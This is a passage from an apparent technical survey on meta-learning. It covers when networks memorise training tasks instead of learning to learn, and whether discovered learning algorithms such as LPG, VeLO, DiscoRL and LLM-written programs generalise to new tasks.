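Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

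I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where ŷ is the prediction, D is the labelled evidence for the task, x is the new input and θ is the meta-trained weights. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice, a value of zero means that replacing the evidence with evidence from another task would not change the prediction.

Memorisation can't work if the training tasks are mutually exclusive, meaning that no single function solves them all. Researchers usually achieve this in image classification by shuffling the labels. If cats are class 2 in one task and class 5 in the next, the learner can't determine the label from a picture of a cat alone, so it has to use the task's examples.

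Shuffling isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests medication, where each patient is a task and their medical history is the evidence. A designer can't assign drugs to symptoms at random. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) describes designing mutually exclusive tasks as laborious and heavily dependent on the problem.

The alternative is to make memorising expensive. A network that recalls answers has to hold them in its weights. Storing 50 reference angles to the nearest degree takes about 50 × log₂ 360, or 425 bits, and the network must also be able to tell the objects apart. A network that works out the reference pose from the evidence doesn't need to store any of this. Yin and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the information in the weights:

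total loss = prediction error + β × KL(q(θ), r(θ))

Here q(θ) describes each weight as a range of likely values instead of a single number, r(θ) is a fixed, uninformative range, and KL measures how far q(θ) is from r(θ). The penalty is larger for weights that need precise values. It applies only to the weights that stay fixed while the learner adapts, so the part that processes the evidence can be as complex as necessary.

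They tested the penalty on MAML, which learns starting weights, and on the conditional neural process (CNP), which condenses the evidence into a summary and feeds it to a predictor. In the two classification tests, each class kept the same label in every task, which made memorising possible:

| Test on new tasks | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pose prediction, MAML (squared error) | 5.39 | 2.26 |
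| Pose prediction, CNP (squared error) | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, one example of each of 20 characters, MAML | 7.8% correct | 83.3% correct |
| MiniImagenet, one example of each of 5 classes, MAML | 26.3% correct | 43.6% correct |

Guessing would score 5% on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, so MAML had learned almost nothing useful for new characters. The result on MiniImagenet, a collection of photographs, is less impressive because picking the most similar labelled image scores 41.1%. Weight decay, a standard method that shrinks all the weights, reduced the CNP's error in pose prediction only to 6.86.

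In pose prediction, training runs ended in one of two solutions, and the one that memorised had the lower training error. Better optimisation of the original objective would therefore make memorising more likely. The penalty's strength, β, needs tuning. If it is too low, the network still memorises, and if it is too high, the network can't store what it needs for any task. Yin and colleagues chose β using a separate set of held-out tasks, so the method still needs extra tasks.

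### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

A designer can also create so many tasks that a network struggles to store them. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made each task in two steps:

1. Multiply every image by the same random matrix, so that each new pixel is a random mixture of all the old ones.
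2. Shuffle the ten labels, so that every 3 might now have the label 7.

The resulting images look like noise to a person, but images of the same digit still have a lot in common. A transformer received a sequence of these images and had to predict each label before seeing it. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement within a sequence had to come from the examples.

Kirsch and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and last predictions, and found three kinds of behaviour as they increased the number of training tasks:

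| Number of training tasks | On training tasks | On unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Accurate from the first image | No improvement with examples |
| Medium | Improves with examples | No improvement with examples |
| Large | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

When trained on a medium number of tasks, the network uses the examples to identify which stored task it is facing. Its accuracy on the training tasks rises as it sees more examples, as it would if it were learning each task, so distinguishing the two requires a test on unseen tasks.

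Learning to learn required at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks and a large enough network. The transition from memorising to generalising was abrupt. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller network repeatedly with different random seeds, it started to find the general solution at about 6,000 tasks. Near that number, some runs memorised and others generalised, with almost none in between. A conventional classifier that saw one image at a time never generalised to unseen tasks, and making it larger only let it memorise more training tasks.

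The general solution also worked on other collections of images. The table shows accuracy after 99 examples, where guessing would score 10%. The transformer and the recurrent network had both trained only on tasks made from MNIST, while gradient descent trained a new classifier on the 99 examples:

| Images | Transformer | Recurrent network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
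| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The transformer learned to classify clothing from examples as well as one meta-trained on clothing. It did poorly on photographs, which are hard to classify from raw pixels with so few examples. Its accuracy on the photographs in CIFAR-10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues processed the images with a network pretrained on ImageNet before giving them to the transformer.

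The recurrent network did badly because its memory was small. A learner has to keep what it picks up from the examples in memory until the next prediction. A recurrent network compresses all of it into a fixed-length list of numbers, while a transformer can look back at every example. Kirsch and colleagues varied the size of the memory in several kinds of network and found that those with similar amounts of memory did about equally well, even though their parameter counts differed greatly.

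Having many tasks also made training harder. In one run, the loss barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer, and some runs had not left it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened it. Using the same order of labels in part of each batch removed the plateau, although it made those tasks easier to memorise. The network memorised first and then learned to learn, so some early memorisation seems to have helped.

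### A threshold in regression

With images, nobody can calculate what a perfect memoriser or a perfect learner would predict. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem where both are known formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and the transformer has to predict

y = w · x + noise

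for a new x after seeing up to 16 pairs of x and y. Training draws on a fixed set of tasks w₁, w₂ and so on, but every sequence contains new values of x and new noise. The two ideal solutions estimate w as follows:

memoriser: ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−(total squared error of wᵢ on the examples) / 2σ²)

ridge regression: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The memoriser averages the training tasks, weighted by how well they fit the examples, and has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Ridge regression works for any w and is the best method for the full distribution of tasks. X and y hold the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

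Suppose w is a single number, the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and the new task is w = 2.2. The noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments, and to keep the sums simple every example is x = 1, y = 2.2:

| Examples seen | Memoriser's estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

On a new task, extra evidence makes the memoriser worse because it puts more weight on the nearest training task. Ridge regression starts with a conservative estimate and approaches the right answer as evidence is added.

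With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), longer training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the memoriser. Above the threshold, longer training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

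Longer lists made the tasks more complex, but the threshold only doubled each time the length doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. A memoriser would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with the length of the list, because it does well only when its training tasks densely cover the space of possible tasks. A transformer can therefore learn a general method from far too few tasks to include one close to every new task.

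Neither this threshold nor the figure of 8,192 tasks from the MNIST experiment applies generally. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer on the same regression problem.

### Can the general solution fade?

A transformer can learn the general solution and later lose it. In the regression experiments, transformers below the threshold first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it as they memorised their tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues found the same pattern in regression, classification and a task of guessing the mix of balls in an urn (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025).

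They explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memoriser fits the training tasks better, but it is more complicated because it has to store them all. In their model, the balance between the two solutions is

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is on the training tasks, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α depend on the network and the problem. Early in training, C outweighs the other term and the general solution wins. The first term grows with training, and the memoriser takes over when the two are equal, at

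N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More tasks increase C, because there is more to store. They also reduce ΔL, because a memoriser with many tasks to choose from gives nearly the same answers as the general solution. If α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks doubles C and halves ΔL, the general solution would last 16 times as long.

With only three constants fitted for each setting, the formula closely matched the transformers' predictions on sequences from their training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet extended it to predictions on new tasks.

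Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute what happens with many tasks. In the urn experiments, transformers kept drifting slowly towards memorising even with a very varied set of tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found that training above the threshold only improved the general solution. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, the threshold may just be the level of task variety above which the general solution takes longer to fade than the experiment lasts. But Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer four times as long and the threshold did not move. The two groups also studied different problems, so both could be right.

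*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) suggests how both patterns could occur. In the paper, transformers predicted sequences in which each state is one of ten and depends only on the previous state, according to a table of probabilities. A general solution has to estimate the table's 90 independent probabilities from the sequence. With 128 training tables, a memoriser needs only 7 bits of information to identify which table it is seeing, so it can predict well after a much shorter sequence.

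Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training tables:

- Below the first, the transformer memorises without ever reaching the best general solution.
- Between the two, it learns the general solution and later replaces it by memorising.
- Above the second, it keeps the general solution however long it trains.

They attribute the first threshold to which of two circuits forms first in the network, a memorising one or a general one. The general circuit takes the same time to form however many tables there are, but memorising takes longer with more tables, so with enough of them the general circuit forms first. The second threshold exists because the network can store and retrieve only a limited number of tables. Just below it, the general solution lasts for a time proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of tables and K₂ is the second threshold, so halving the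 distance to the threshold makes the solution last four times as long. Gibson and colleagues inferred the second threshold partly from this trend, because no experiment can show that a solution lasts forever.

A network can find the general solution even when its training rewards memorising. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that this happens in regression because the general solution is an incomplete version of the memorising one. They analysed kernel regression, which is simple enough to solve mathematically. As it received more data, it first learned the average of the training tasks and then how to adjust that average to fit the examples, at which point it approximated ridge regression. With still more data, it learned finer details of the particular set of training tasks and began to memorise them.

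According to this theory, the number of tasks matters less than whether the set has distinctive details to learn. Turnbull and Simon built a set of only four tasks, each a list of three numbers. The set had an average of zero and the same spread in every direction, so the tasks formed the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A simple network trained on them generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had still not memorised the four after a billion samples.

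They then trained transformers on several sets of 256 tasks. The sets differed mainly in kurtosis, which describes how much of a distribution lies in its extremes. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer first learned the general solution and then memorised the tasks. When kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its usual value, memorisation began later, and when kurtosis was reduced to zero, memorisation did not begin before training ended.

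These results show that adding tasks isn't the only way to delay memorising, but the theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Applying it also requires knowing the distribution of new tasks, and nobody can specify that distribution for the full range of requests to a language model.

In regression, the systems learned the general solution before they memorised tasks, while in the MNIST experiments they did some memorising first. The order may depend on which is easier to learn. Ridge regression is roughly a simple formula, whereas a method for classifying scrambled images is harder to learn than a small bias in the training data.

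### Varied worlds and varied goals

A task for an agent consists of an environment and a reward, and the agent can memorise either. DeepMind's AdA (2023) is the best-known attempt to overcome this memorisation through scale. It used the approach of RL², in which a policy learns within its memory, and trained on an enormous range of tasks in a later version of XLand. The agent had several attempts at each task and could adapt to new tasks about as quickly as people did. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that AdA required a team of developers to adapt a commercial game engine, and that projects on this scale are rare.

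Grigsby and colleagues tested the two kinds of variety separately in a small world called ColorGrid. One version has 81 cells, each with its own reward, and the agent has six episodes to find the best cell and stay there. The cells can appear in any arrangement. Rearranging them changes where each move leads, and changing the reward function changes which cell is best.

Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent similar to RL² on different numbers of map layouts and reward functions, then tested it on new ones. Increasing either number helped, but the gap in performance between training and new tasks closed only when the agent had trained on many of both. This makes sense, because an agent trained on one layout can memorise the map, and an agent trained on a few reward functions can learn to check only the cells those functions reward. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was slightly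 unfair to this agent, which had to learn from recordings of random behaviour instead of collecting its own experience.

Variety can also lower performance if the agent can't tell which conditions it is in. Grigsby and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot that had to copy recorded human movements, and measured the average error in the position of its joints:

| Training | Error in familiar conditions | Error in unfamiliar conditions |
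|---|---|---|
| No changes in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with a network that estimates the conditions | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Without the estimate, the robot learned a compromise between all the conditions, which made it more robust but less accurate in familiar ones. Estimating the conditions from its recent movements recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy.

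Varied rewards may be harder to produce than varied environments. Simulators and language models that write code are making new environments easier to build, but a designer can't anticipate everything an agent will have to do. Grigsby and colleagues therefore combine ordinary meta-training with a method that trains the agent on many possible objectives without designed rewards. They report that the resulting agent did as well on familiar kinds of reward as one trained with ordinary meta-training alone, and could also adapt to reward functions outside its training set.

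### Language agents with several attempts

Ordinary RL gives a language agent no reward for discovering something that would help only on its next attempt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), by Yulun Jiang and others, instead rewards the agent for its results over several attempts at the same task. Between attempts, the agent writes a reflection on the last one, which it can read during the next. Its weights stay fixed within a task, as in RL². These agents did better than those trained with ordinary RL at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, at Minesweeper and in a simulated online shop.

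An agent's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts (pass@k) rises with k even if it learns nothing between them, so eventual success doesn't show learning. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If it learns from its failures, and its chance rises to 35% on the second attempt and 50% on the third, the total is 1 − 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.5, or 74%. The difference of 25 percentage points is the benefit of learning. Researchers can measure it by comparing the agent's pass@k with and without its memory erased between attempts.

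### When learning isn't worth its cost

An outer loop can also select fixed behaviour because learning would take too long. Suppose an agent can always pull a safe lever that pays 0.6. Of 20 other levers, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and the good lever is different in each task. An agent that tries them in turn needs 10.5 pulls on average to find it, then keeps pulling it:

| Pulls per task | Total from the safe lever | Average total from searching |
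|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 90.5 |

With 20 pulls per task, the best policy ignores the other levers, even though every task has a better one. Training on more tasks of the same length would not change this. Unlike a network that has memorised 50 objects, the agent will do as well as possible on new tasks of that length. But if it later gets 100 pulls, it will earn 60 when it could have earned about 90.

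In a related biological process, the Baldwin effect, a behaviour that individuals once had to learn becomes innate over generations because those born with it have an advantage over those who must learn it. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) used mathematical analysis and meta-trained networks to study when behaviour is learned and when it is fixed. Fixed behaviour emerged when the environment varied little, and also when adapting would have been valuable but would have taken too much of the agent's lifetime.

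### Conditions that favour learning

Learning has an advantage over recall only if the evidence contains something that the learner can't get from the input or its weights. Designers can arrange this by shuffling labels or removing clues that identify the task. The evidence must also arrive early enough for the learner to use it, so tasks need enough examples or attempts.

A larger model can help or hurt. In the MNIST experiments, small transformers could not learn to learn however many tasks they had, and more memory for examples helped. But a larger network can also store more tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that making their smaller transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed to avoid memorising, though widening their larger one had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw more memorising in wider networks. Enlarging a model without adding tasks may therefore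 cause it to memorise them instead of learning to learn.

Restricting the weights has the opposite effect. In the regression experiments, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. Another option is to stop training before the general solution fades. To know when to stop, the designer has to track the score on held-out tasks that resemble the ones the system will face, because the training loss keeps falling as the network memorises.

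## Do discovered learning algorithms work on tasks they were not discovered on?

Most experiments on memorisation test a learner on new tasks of the same kind as its training tasks, such as new scrambles of the same digits. A general learning algorithm should also work on different kinds of task. To test this, researchers discover an algorithm on one set of tasks, freeze it, and use it to train new agents or networks on other tasks. The algorithms usually still work, but they often lose some or all of their advantage over human-designed algorithms.

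### From grid worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues discovered Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) in 2020 using 15 toy environments. In ten, an agent collects objects on a grid. In the other five, the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end of the episode. They then used LPG to train new agents on Atari games, which are far more complex.

The main baseline was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard hand-designed algorithm. LPG did better than A2C on most of the tasks it was discovered on but worse overall on Atari, although its agents beat human scores in 14 games. LPG outperformed A2C in Tutankham, learned slowly in Breakout, and settled too early on a poor strategy in Yars' Revenge. Oh and colleagues conclude that LPG specialises in certain types of problem, which would explain why it didn't outperform A2C in most Atari games.

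Rules discovered on more of the toy environments reached human level in more Atari games, and the tasks with delayed rewards were especially helpful. However, the sets of environments differed in both size and type, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of better ones.

### Choosing the discovery tasks

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, tested separately how the number and the content of training tasks affect the discovered learning rule. They ran LPG's discovery process on smaller and larger sets of random grid worlds, then tested the resulting rules on MinAtar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Larger sets produced better rules. But five grid worlds that people had designed to involve chance and delayed rewards produced a better rule than 64 random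 ones.

Their method, GROOVE, finds useful levels automatically. Like PAIRED, it looks for high regret, but it measures the regret of a learning algorithm instead of a policy:

1. One new agent learns a level with the current version of the discovered rule.
2. Another new agent learns the same level with A2C.
3. GROOVE subtracts the first agent's final score from the second's.
4. Levels with a large difference go into a collection that later agents practise on.

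As with PAIRED, a maze that neither agent learns to solve has zero regret. Jackson and colleagues also tried measuring regret against the best possible policy, which they could calculate for grid worlds, but this produced rules that did worse on all four MinAtar games. They suggest that this standard is misleading because it doesn't account for how long learning takes. A maze in which the best possible policy scores 0.9 would have high regret even if no algorithm could learn to solve it in time.

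After discovery on grid worlds alone, GROOVE had a higher average score than LPG in 39 Atari games, a lower one in 17 and the same in one. On new grid worlds, the two did about equally well on the easier levels, but LPG failed to reach 75% of A2C's score on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE. Choosing the discovery tasks therefore improved the learning rule on grid worlds and on Atari. The best hand-designed algorithms still beat both methods on Atari.

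GROOVE's search took three hours on one graphics processor. The original LPG search took 24 hours on 16 cores of a TPU, Google's processor for machine learning. Both relied on very simple environments to keep computation this low, and Jackson and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for more complex ones.

### An optimiser that cost 4,000 TPU-months

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google tested whether far more computing power and task variety would produce a general optimiser. They used between 1,000 and 4,000 processors for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. The optimiser, also called VeLO, trains neural networks of all kinds, not just RL agents. For each discovery task, a program chose a type of network, a dataset, a loss function and details such as the network's size. It sometimes altered the task further, for example by changing the numerical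 precision.

The main test compared VeLO with Adam on 83 tasks that people had designed. Adam used the best of 15 learning rates for each task, while VeLO had no task-specific tuning. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also usually beat another optimiser that had 1,000 tuning trials per task.

These figures count training steps, not time, and a learned optimiser needs extra computation at each step. The test tasks were also similar to the discovery tasks, and all were small enough to train on one processor in under an hour. The results are strong evidence that VeLO works on new tasks similar to those it was discovered on, but weaker evidence that it works on other kinds of task. Metz and colleagues found that it could fail or perform worse than the baselines, including on much larger models and much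 longer training runs than those it was discovered on.

A later evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), disputed the main claims about VeLO. It found that VeLO did not reliably train networks faster than competing optimisers or find better solutions. VeLO also requires the total number of training steps in advance, which weakens the claim that it needs no tuning.

VeLO must be given the number of training steps in advance because Metz and colleagues scored it only on the loss at the end of training. In the middle of a run, the loss can stay flat or even rise. Someone who stops a 100,000-step run halfway could therefore get a worse network than someone who asked for 50,000 steps at the start. The outer loop also rewarded a low loss on the training data, which doesn't guarantee that the trained network will do well on new data.

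### DiscoRL's own games and new ones

The strongest evidence that a discovered rule can work on new kinds of task comes from DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They discovered a second, Disco103, on those games plus the 16 Procgen games and the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, in which an agent moves through 3D worlds.

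Disco57 is best known for its Atari score of 13.86, on a scale where a human tester scores 1. The score is an interquartile mean, which is the average after removing the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Disco57 outperformed all earlier RL algorithms on this measure, including MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

But these were the games the outer loop had used to discover the rule. Every agent in the test started from scratch, so none of them had memorised a game. The rule itself could still suit Atari games particularly well, just as LPG suited grid worlds. The score shows how good a rule the search can find for a given set of games, so the results on other benchmarks are a better test of generality:

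| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Discovery tasks; beat MuZero | Discovery tasks; similar to Disco57 |
| Procgen | Unseen; beat PPO and MuZero | Discovery tasks; better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | Discovery tasks; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; about human level |
| NetHack | Unseen; third place in a past competition | Unseen; better than Disco57 |
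| Sokoban | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero |

The Procgen results are especially informative because Disco57 beat strong hand-designed algorithms on games that played no part in its discovery. Crafter is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and NetHack is a long, complicated dungeon game. The NetHack ranking comes from a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. Unlike the leading entries, Disco57 used no special knowledge of the game. Oh and colleagues also trained an agent with IMPALA in the same settings, and it did much worse, so the network or the amount of training is unlikely to explain Disco57's result.

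Disco103, which was discovered on more varied tasks than the earlier version, improved on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Neither version had used these for discovery, so the improvements show better generalisation. Disco103 also improved on Procgen and DMLab-30, but those benchmarks were now part of its discovery set, so these improvements don't show better generalisation. The comparison can't show why Disco103 was better, because the new games increased the number, variety and difficulty of the tasks all at once.

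Oh and colleagues also varied the number of Atari games used for discovery and found that rules discovered on more games did better on Procgen. This is cleaner evidence that more tasks help, because every test game was unseen and all the discovery games came from the same collection.

The Disco57 paper also reports a search on 57 grid worlds, which produced a rule that did much worse than Disco57 on Atari. The paper presents this as evidence that discovery needs complex environments. But Disco57 was discovered on Atari and the other rule was not, which may explain part of the difference. A test on Procgen would have been fairer, because neither rule was discovered there.

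The searches varied enormously in cost:

| Rule | Discovery tasks | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|
| LPG | 15 toy environments | 16 TPU cores for 24 hours |
| GROOVE | Generated grid worlds | 1 graphics processor for 3 hours |
| VeLO | Generated network-training problems | About 4,000 TPU-months |
| Disco103 | 103 games | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |

The search for Disco103 used about 123,000 core-hours, 320 times as many as the search for LPG. That is about 170 core-months, far less than VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months, although the searches used different hardware and the units may not be directly comparable. The search for Disco57 found its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, as much experience as three agents get in the published Atari tests, where each trains for 200 million steps. However, each step of discovery takes more computation than a step of ordinary training, because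 the outer loop has to backpropagate through the agents' updates.

### Tests of Disco103 by other researchers

Oh and colleagues released Disco103's weights, so others could test it. Gaspard used it as a reference in his GREMLIN experiment, in which he trained five new agents per task for 4 million steps with each algorithm:

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
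| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on two of the six tasks, Qbert and Seaquest. Both are Atari games, so they were among its discovery tasks. Only Acrobot and LunarLander were from outside its discovery benchmarks, and DQN did better on both.

This test was much smaller than the published ones. The agents had small networks, read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for a fraction of the usual time. Disco103's average score in Qbert was still rising, from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million. In Seaquest, scores varied so much between agents that Disco103's lead over DQN could be due to chance. The experiment shows that Disco103 isn't better than an old hand-designed algorithm in every setting, but it doesn't contradict the results for large agents with long training.

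*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 on a kind of task absent from its discovery, cooperating with a partner that is also learning. The hand-designed baseline was MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents averaged 18.49 points with the partners they had trained with but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents averaged 9.96 with unfamiliar partners and collided with or blocked them less often (13% compared with 28% for MAPPO).

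On a task where agents had to reach assigned places, MAPPO was ahead of Disco103 after about 131,000 training steps but behind after about a million. Luo and Li also found that a team's score can overstate what an individual agent has learned. In the shorter runs, the score of the Disco103 agent's team rose by 1.07 points, but when they put the trained agent back with its original, untrained partner, the pair scored 0.12 points less than before training. Most of the improvement therefore depended on changes in the partner.

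The two systems also differ in their networks and in how they reuse past experience. Luo and Li ran control experiments to check some of these differences, but the results still compare whole systems more than update rules alone.

### Do programs written by language models generalise better?

When a language model writes a new algorithm, it usually starts from one that people already use. In their 2025 comparison of search methods, Goldie and colleagues tested whether this starting point affects how well the new algorithm generalises. They discovered algorithms on either the simulated robot Ant or four MinAtar games, then tested them on other tasks, including other simulated robots, Cartpole and a version of Crafter.

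In one search, Goldie and colleagues looked for a replacement for the part of PPO that stops the policy from changing too much in one update. Programs written by o3-mini scored significantly worse on the discovery tasks than a neural network that evolution had optimised for the same job, but they did best on the other tasks. The researchers found the programs' success on other tasks unsurprising, because the programs were similar to PPO, which already works on many kinds of task.

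They found much the same pattern with OPEN, the learned optimiser. A version with a memory, discovered on MinAtar, did well there but did worse than the language model's optimiser on other tasks. They describe the network as effective but overfitted. The language model's optimiser was the close copy of Adam mentioned earlier, so its success mostly shows how well Adam generalises.

However, the language model's programs used learning rates that Goldie and colleagues had tuned on each test task for the original hand-designed algorithm, whereas the learned optimiser received no per-task tuning. Part of the programs' advantage may therefore come from tuning on tasks that were supposed to be unseen. Researchers could measure how much by giving the learned optimiser an adjustable learning rate and the same number of tuning runs.

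A program written by a language model can generalise without performing worse on the discovery tasks. In a search for an optimiser with only a few simple inputs, o3-mini's program was the best on both the discovery tasks and new ones. When Goldie and colleagues gave o3-mini all of OPEN's inputs and a version of the task without memory, its program did very badly on both. Starting from a good algorithm helped only when the model could interpret the inputs available to the new one.

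### Keeping the test hidden

A language model can also overfit while it edits code, because it sees how each version scores. DiscoGen, the task generator that Goldie and colleagues introduced in 2026, addresses this by hiding the final test. For each task, it does the following:

1. It chooses an area of machine learning, the parts of the algorithm that the agent may edit, and separate datasets or environments for discovery and testing.
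2. The agent edits the algorithm, runs it on the discovery set and uses the results to improve it.
3. After the agent has finished, DiscoGen restores any files it was not allowed to change.
4. Only then does DiscoGen create the test code, which trains a new model with the finished algorithm on each hidden dataset or environment.

For example, an agent might develop a loss function using Ant and the game Freeway without knowing that the test will use a robot that pushes objects and a version of Crafter.

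Goldie and colleagues gave a fixed set of these tasks to agents built on three language models. They rated the agents with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a larger difference in rating means a higher chance of winning a direct comparison. The baseline was the standard algorithm, which the agents could always have written themselves:

| Algorithm from | Rating on discovery tasks | Rating on hidden tests |
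|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

Elo ratings are relative, so the useful figure is the distance from the baseline in each column. DeepSeek's agent was 98 points behind on the discovery tasks and 146 behind on the hidden tests. Under the usual Elo formula, its chance of beating the baseline falls from about 36% to 30%. Devstral2's agent also fell further behind, from 181 points to 216, but the agent built on GPT-OSS moved closer. Goldie and colleagues describe the widening gaps as a sign of overfitting. The effect is modest and varies by model. The larger and more basic problem is that the agents did worse than the baseline even on the discovery tasks.

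Many attempts didn't produce a working algorithm. DeepSeek's agent produced one in 66% of attempts, and the other two agents in about 52%. Some failures were programming errors. In others, the agent had written the dimensions of the discovery data directly into the code, so the program broke when the hidden data had a different shape. This is a literal form of overfitting, and testing only on the discovery datasets would not have revealed it.

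Goldie and colleagues also used DiscoGen to improve an agent instead of a single algorithm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for DeepSeek's agent 30 times, trying to raise its scores on hidden tests. In one run, all 30 rounds used the same task, while others spread the rounds over 5, 10 or 30 tasks. They then tested the resulting agents on new tasks:

| Tasks used for tuning | Discovery score, familiar areas | Hidden-test score, familiar areas | Hidden-test score, new areas |
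|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

The hidden-test ratings, which are also Elo ratings, rose steadily as the number of tasks increased, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had left out. The improvement in those areas was small, and the uncertainty ranges for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. The number of tuning rounds was always the same, so extra tuning can't explain the trend. The instructions written for one or a few tasks mostly covered the details of those tasks, while those written for 30 contained more general advice.

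The discovery scores show no such trend. The agent tuned on five tasks had a slightly better discovery score than the one tuned on 30, but it did 89 points worse on hidden tests in familiar areas.

### One search method for many games

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, September 2026) describes a search for a general method of playing games. Language models rewrote parts of Monte Carlo tree search, which plans a move by simulating many possible continuations and exploring the promising ones more. Monte Carlo tree search plans during the game instead of changing an agent's weights through practice, so the project tests the discovery of general algorithms but not of learning rules.

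Li and colleagues point out that if one program contains both the planning method and knowledge of a particular game, changes to it tend to overfit to the quirks of that game's rules. They therefore evolved two separate kinds of code. One kind decides which moves to explore and how to combine the results, and has to work for every game. The other estimates which moves and positions are good in one game. To score a new planning method, they gave it the same game knowledge as a standard one and calculated

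improvement = (new score − standard score) / (highest possible score − standard score)

If the highest possible score is 1 and the standard method scores 0.6, a new method that scores 0.7 closes 0.1 of the 0.4 gap, which is an improvement of 25%. Both methods use the same knowledge of the game, so a good estimate of the position can't give a poor planning method an advantage. Averaging over many games and leaving out the most extreme results also keeps one unusual game from determining which method survives.

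The discovered methods were compared with 15 existing forms of tree search in more than 400 environments, including the training games, other games designed by people, and games generated by a program. Every method had the same computing budget. Methods discovered in several independent runs were consistently among the highest rated and beat most of the baselines in direct comparisons, including on unseen games. They also remained competitive when trained neural networks supplied the game knowledge.

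One discovered method ranked first in all four groups of tests. Li and colleagues featured it because it was the most consistent of their runs, so its results probably overstate what a typical run would achieve. Several independent runs did well, which is better evidence that the approach generalises.

### What do the rules that transfer have in common?

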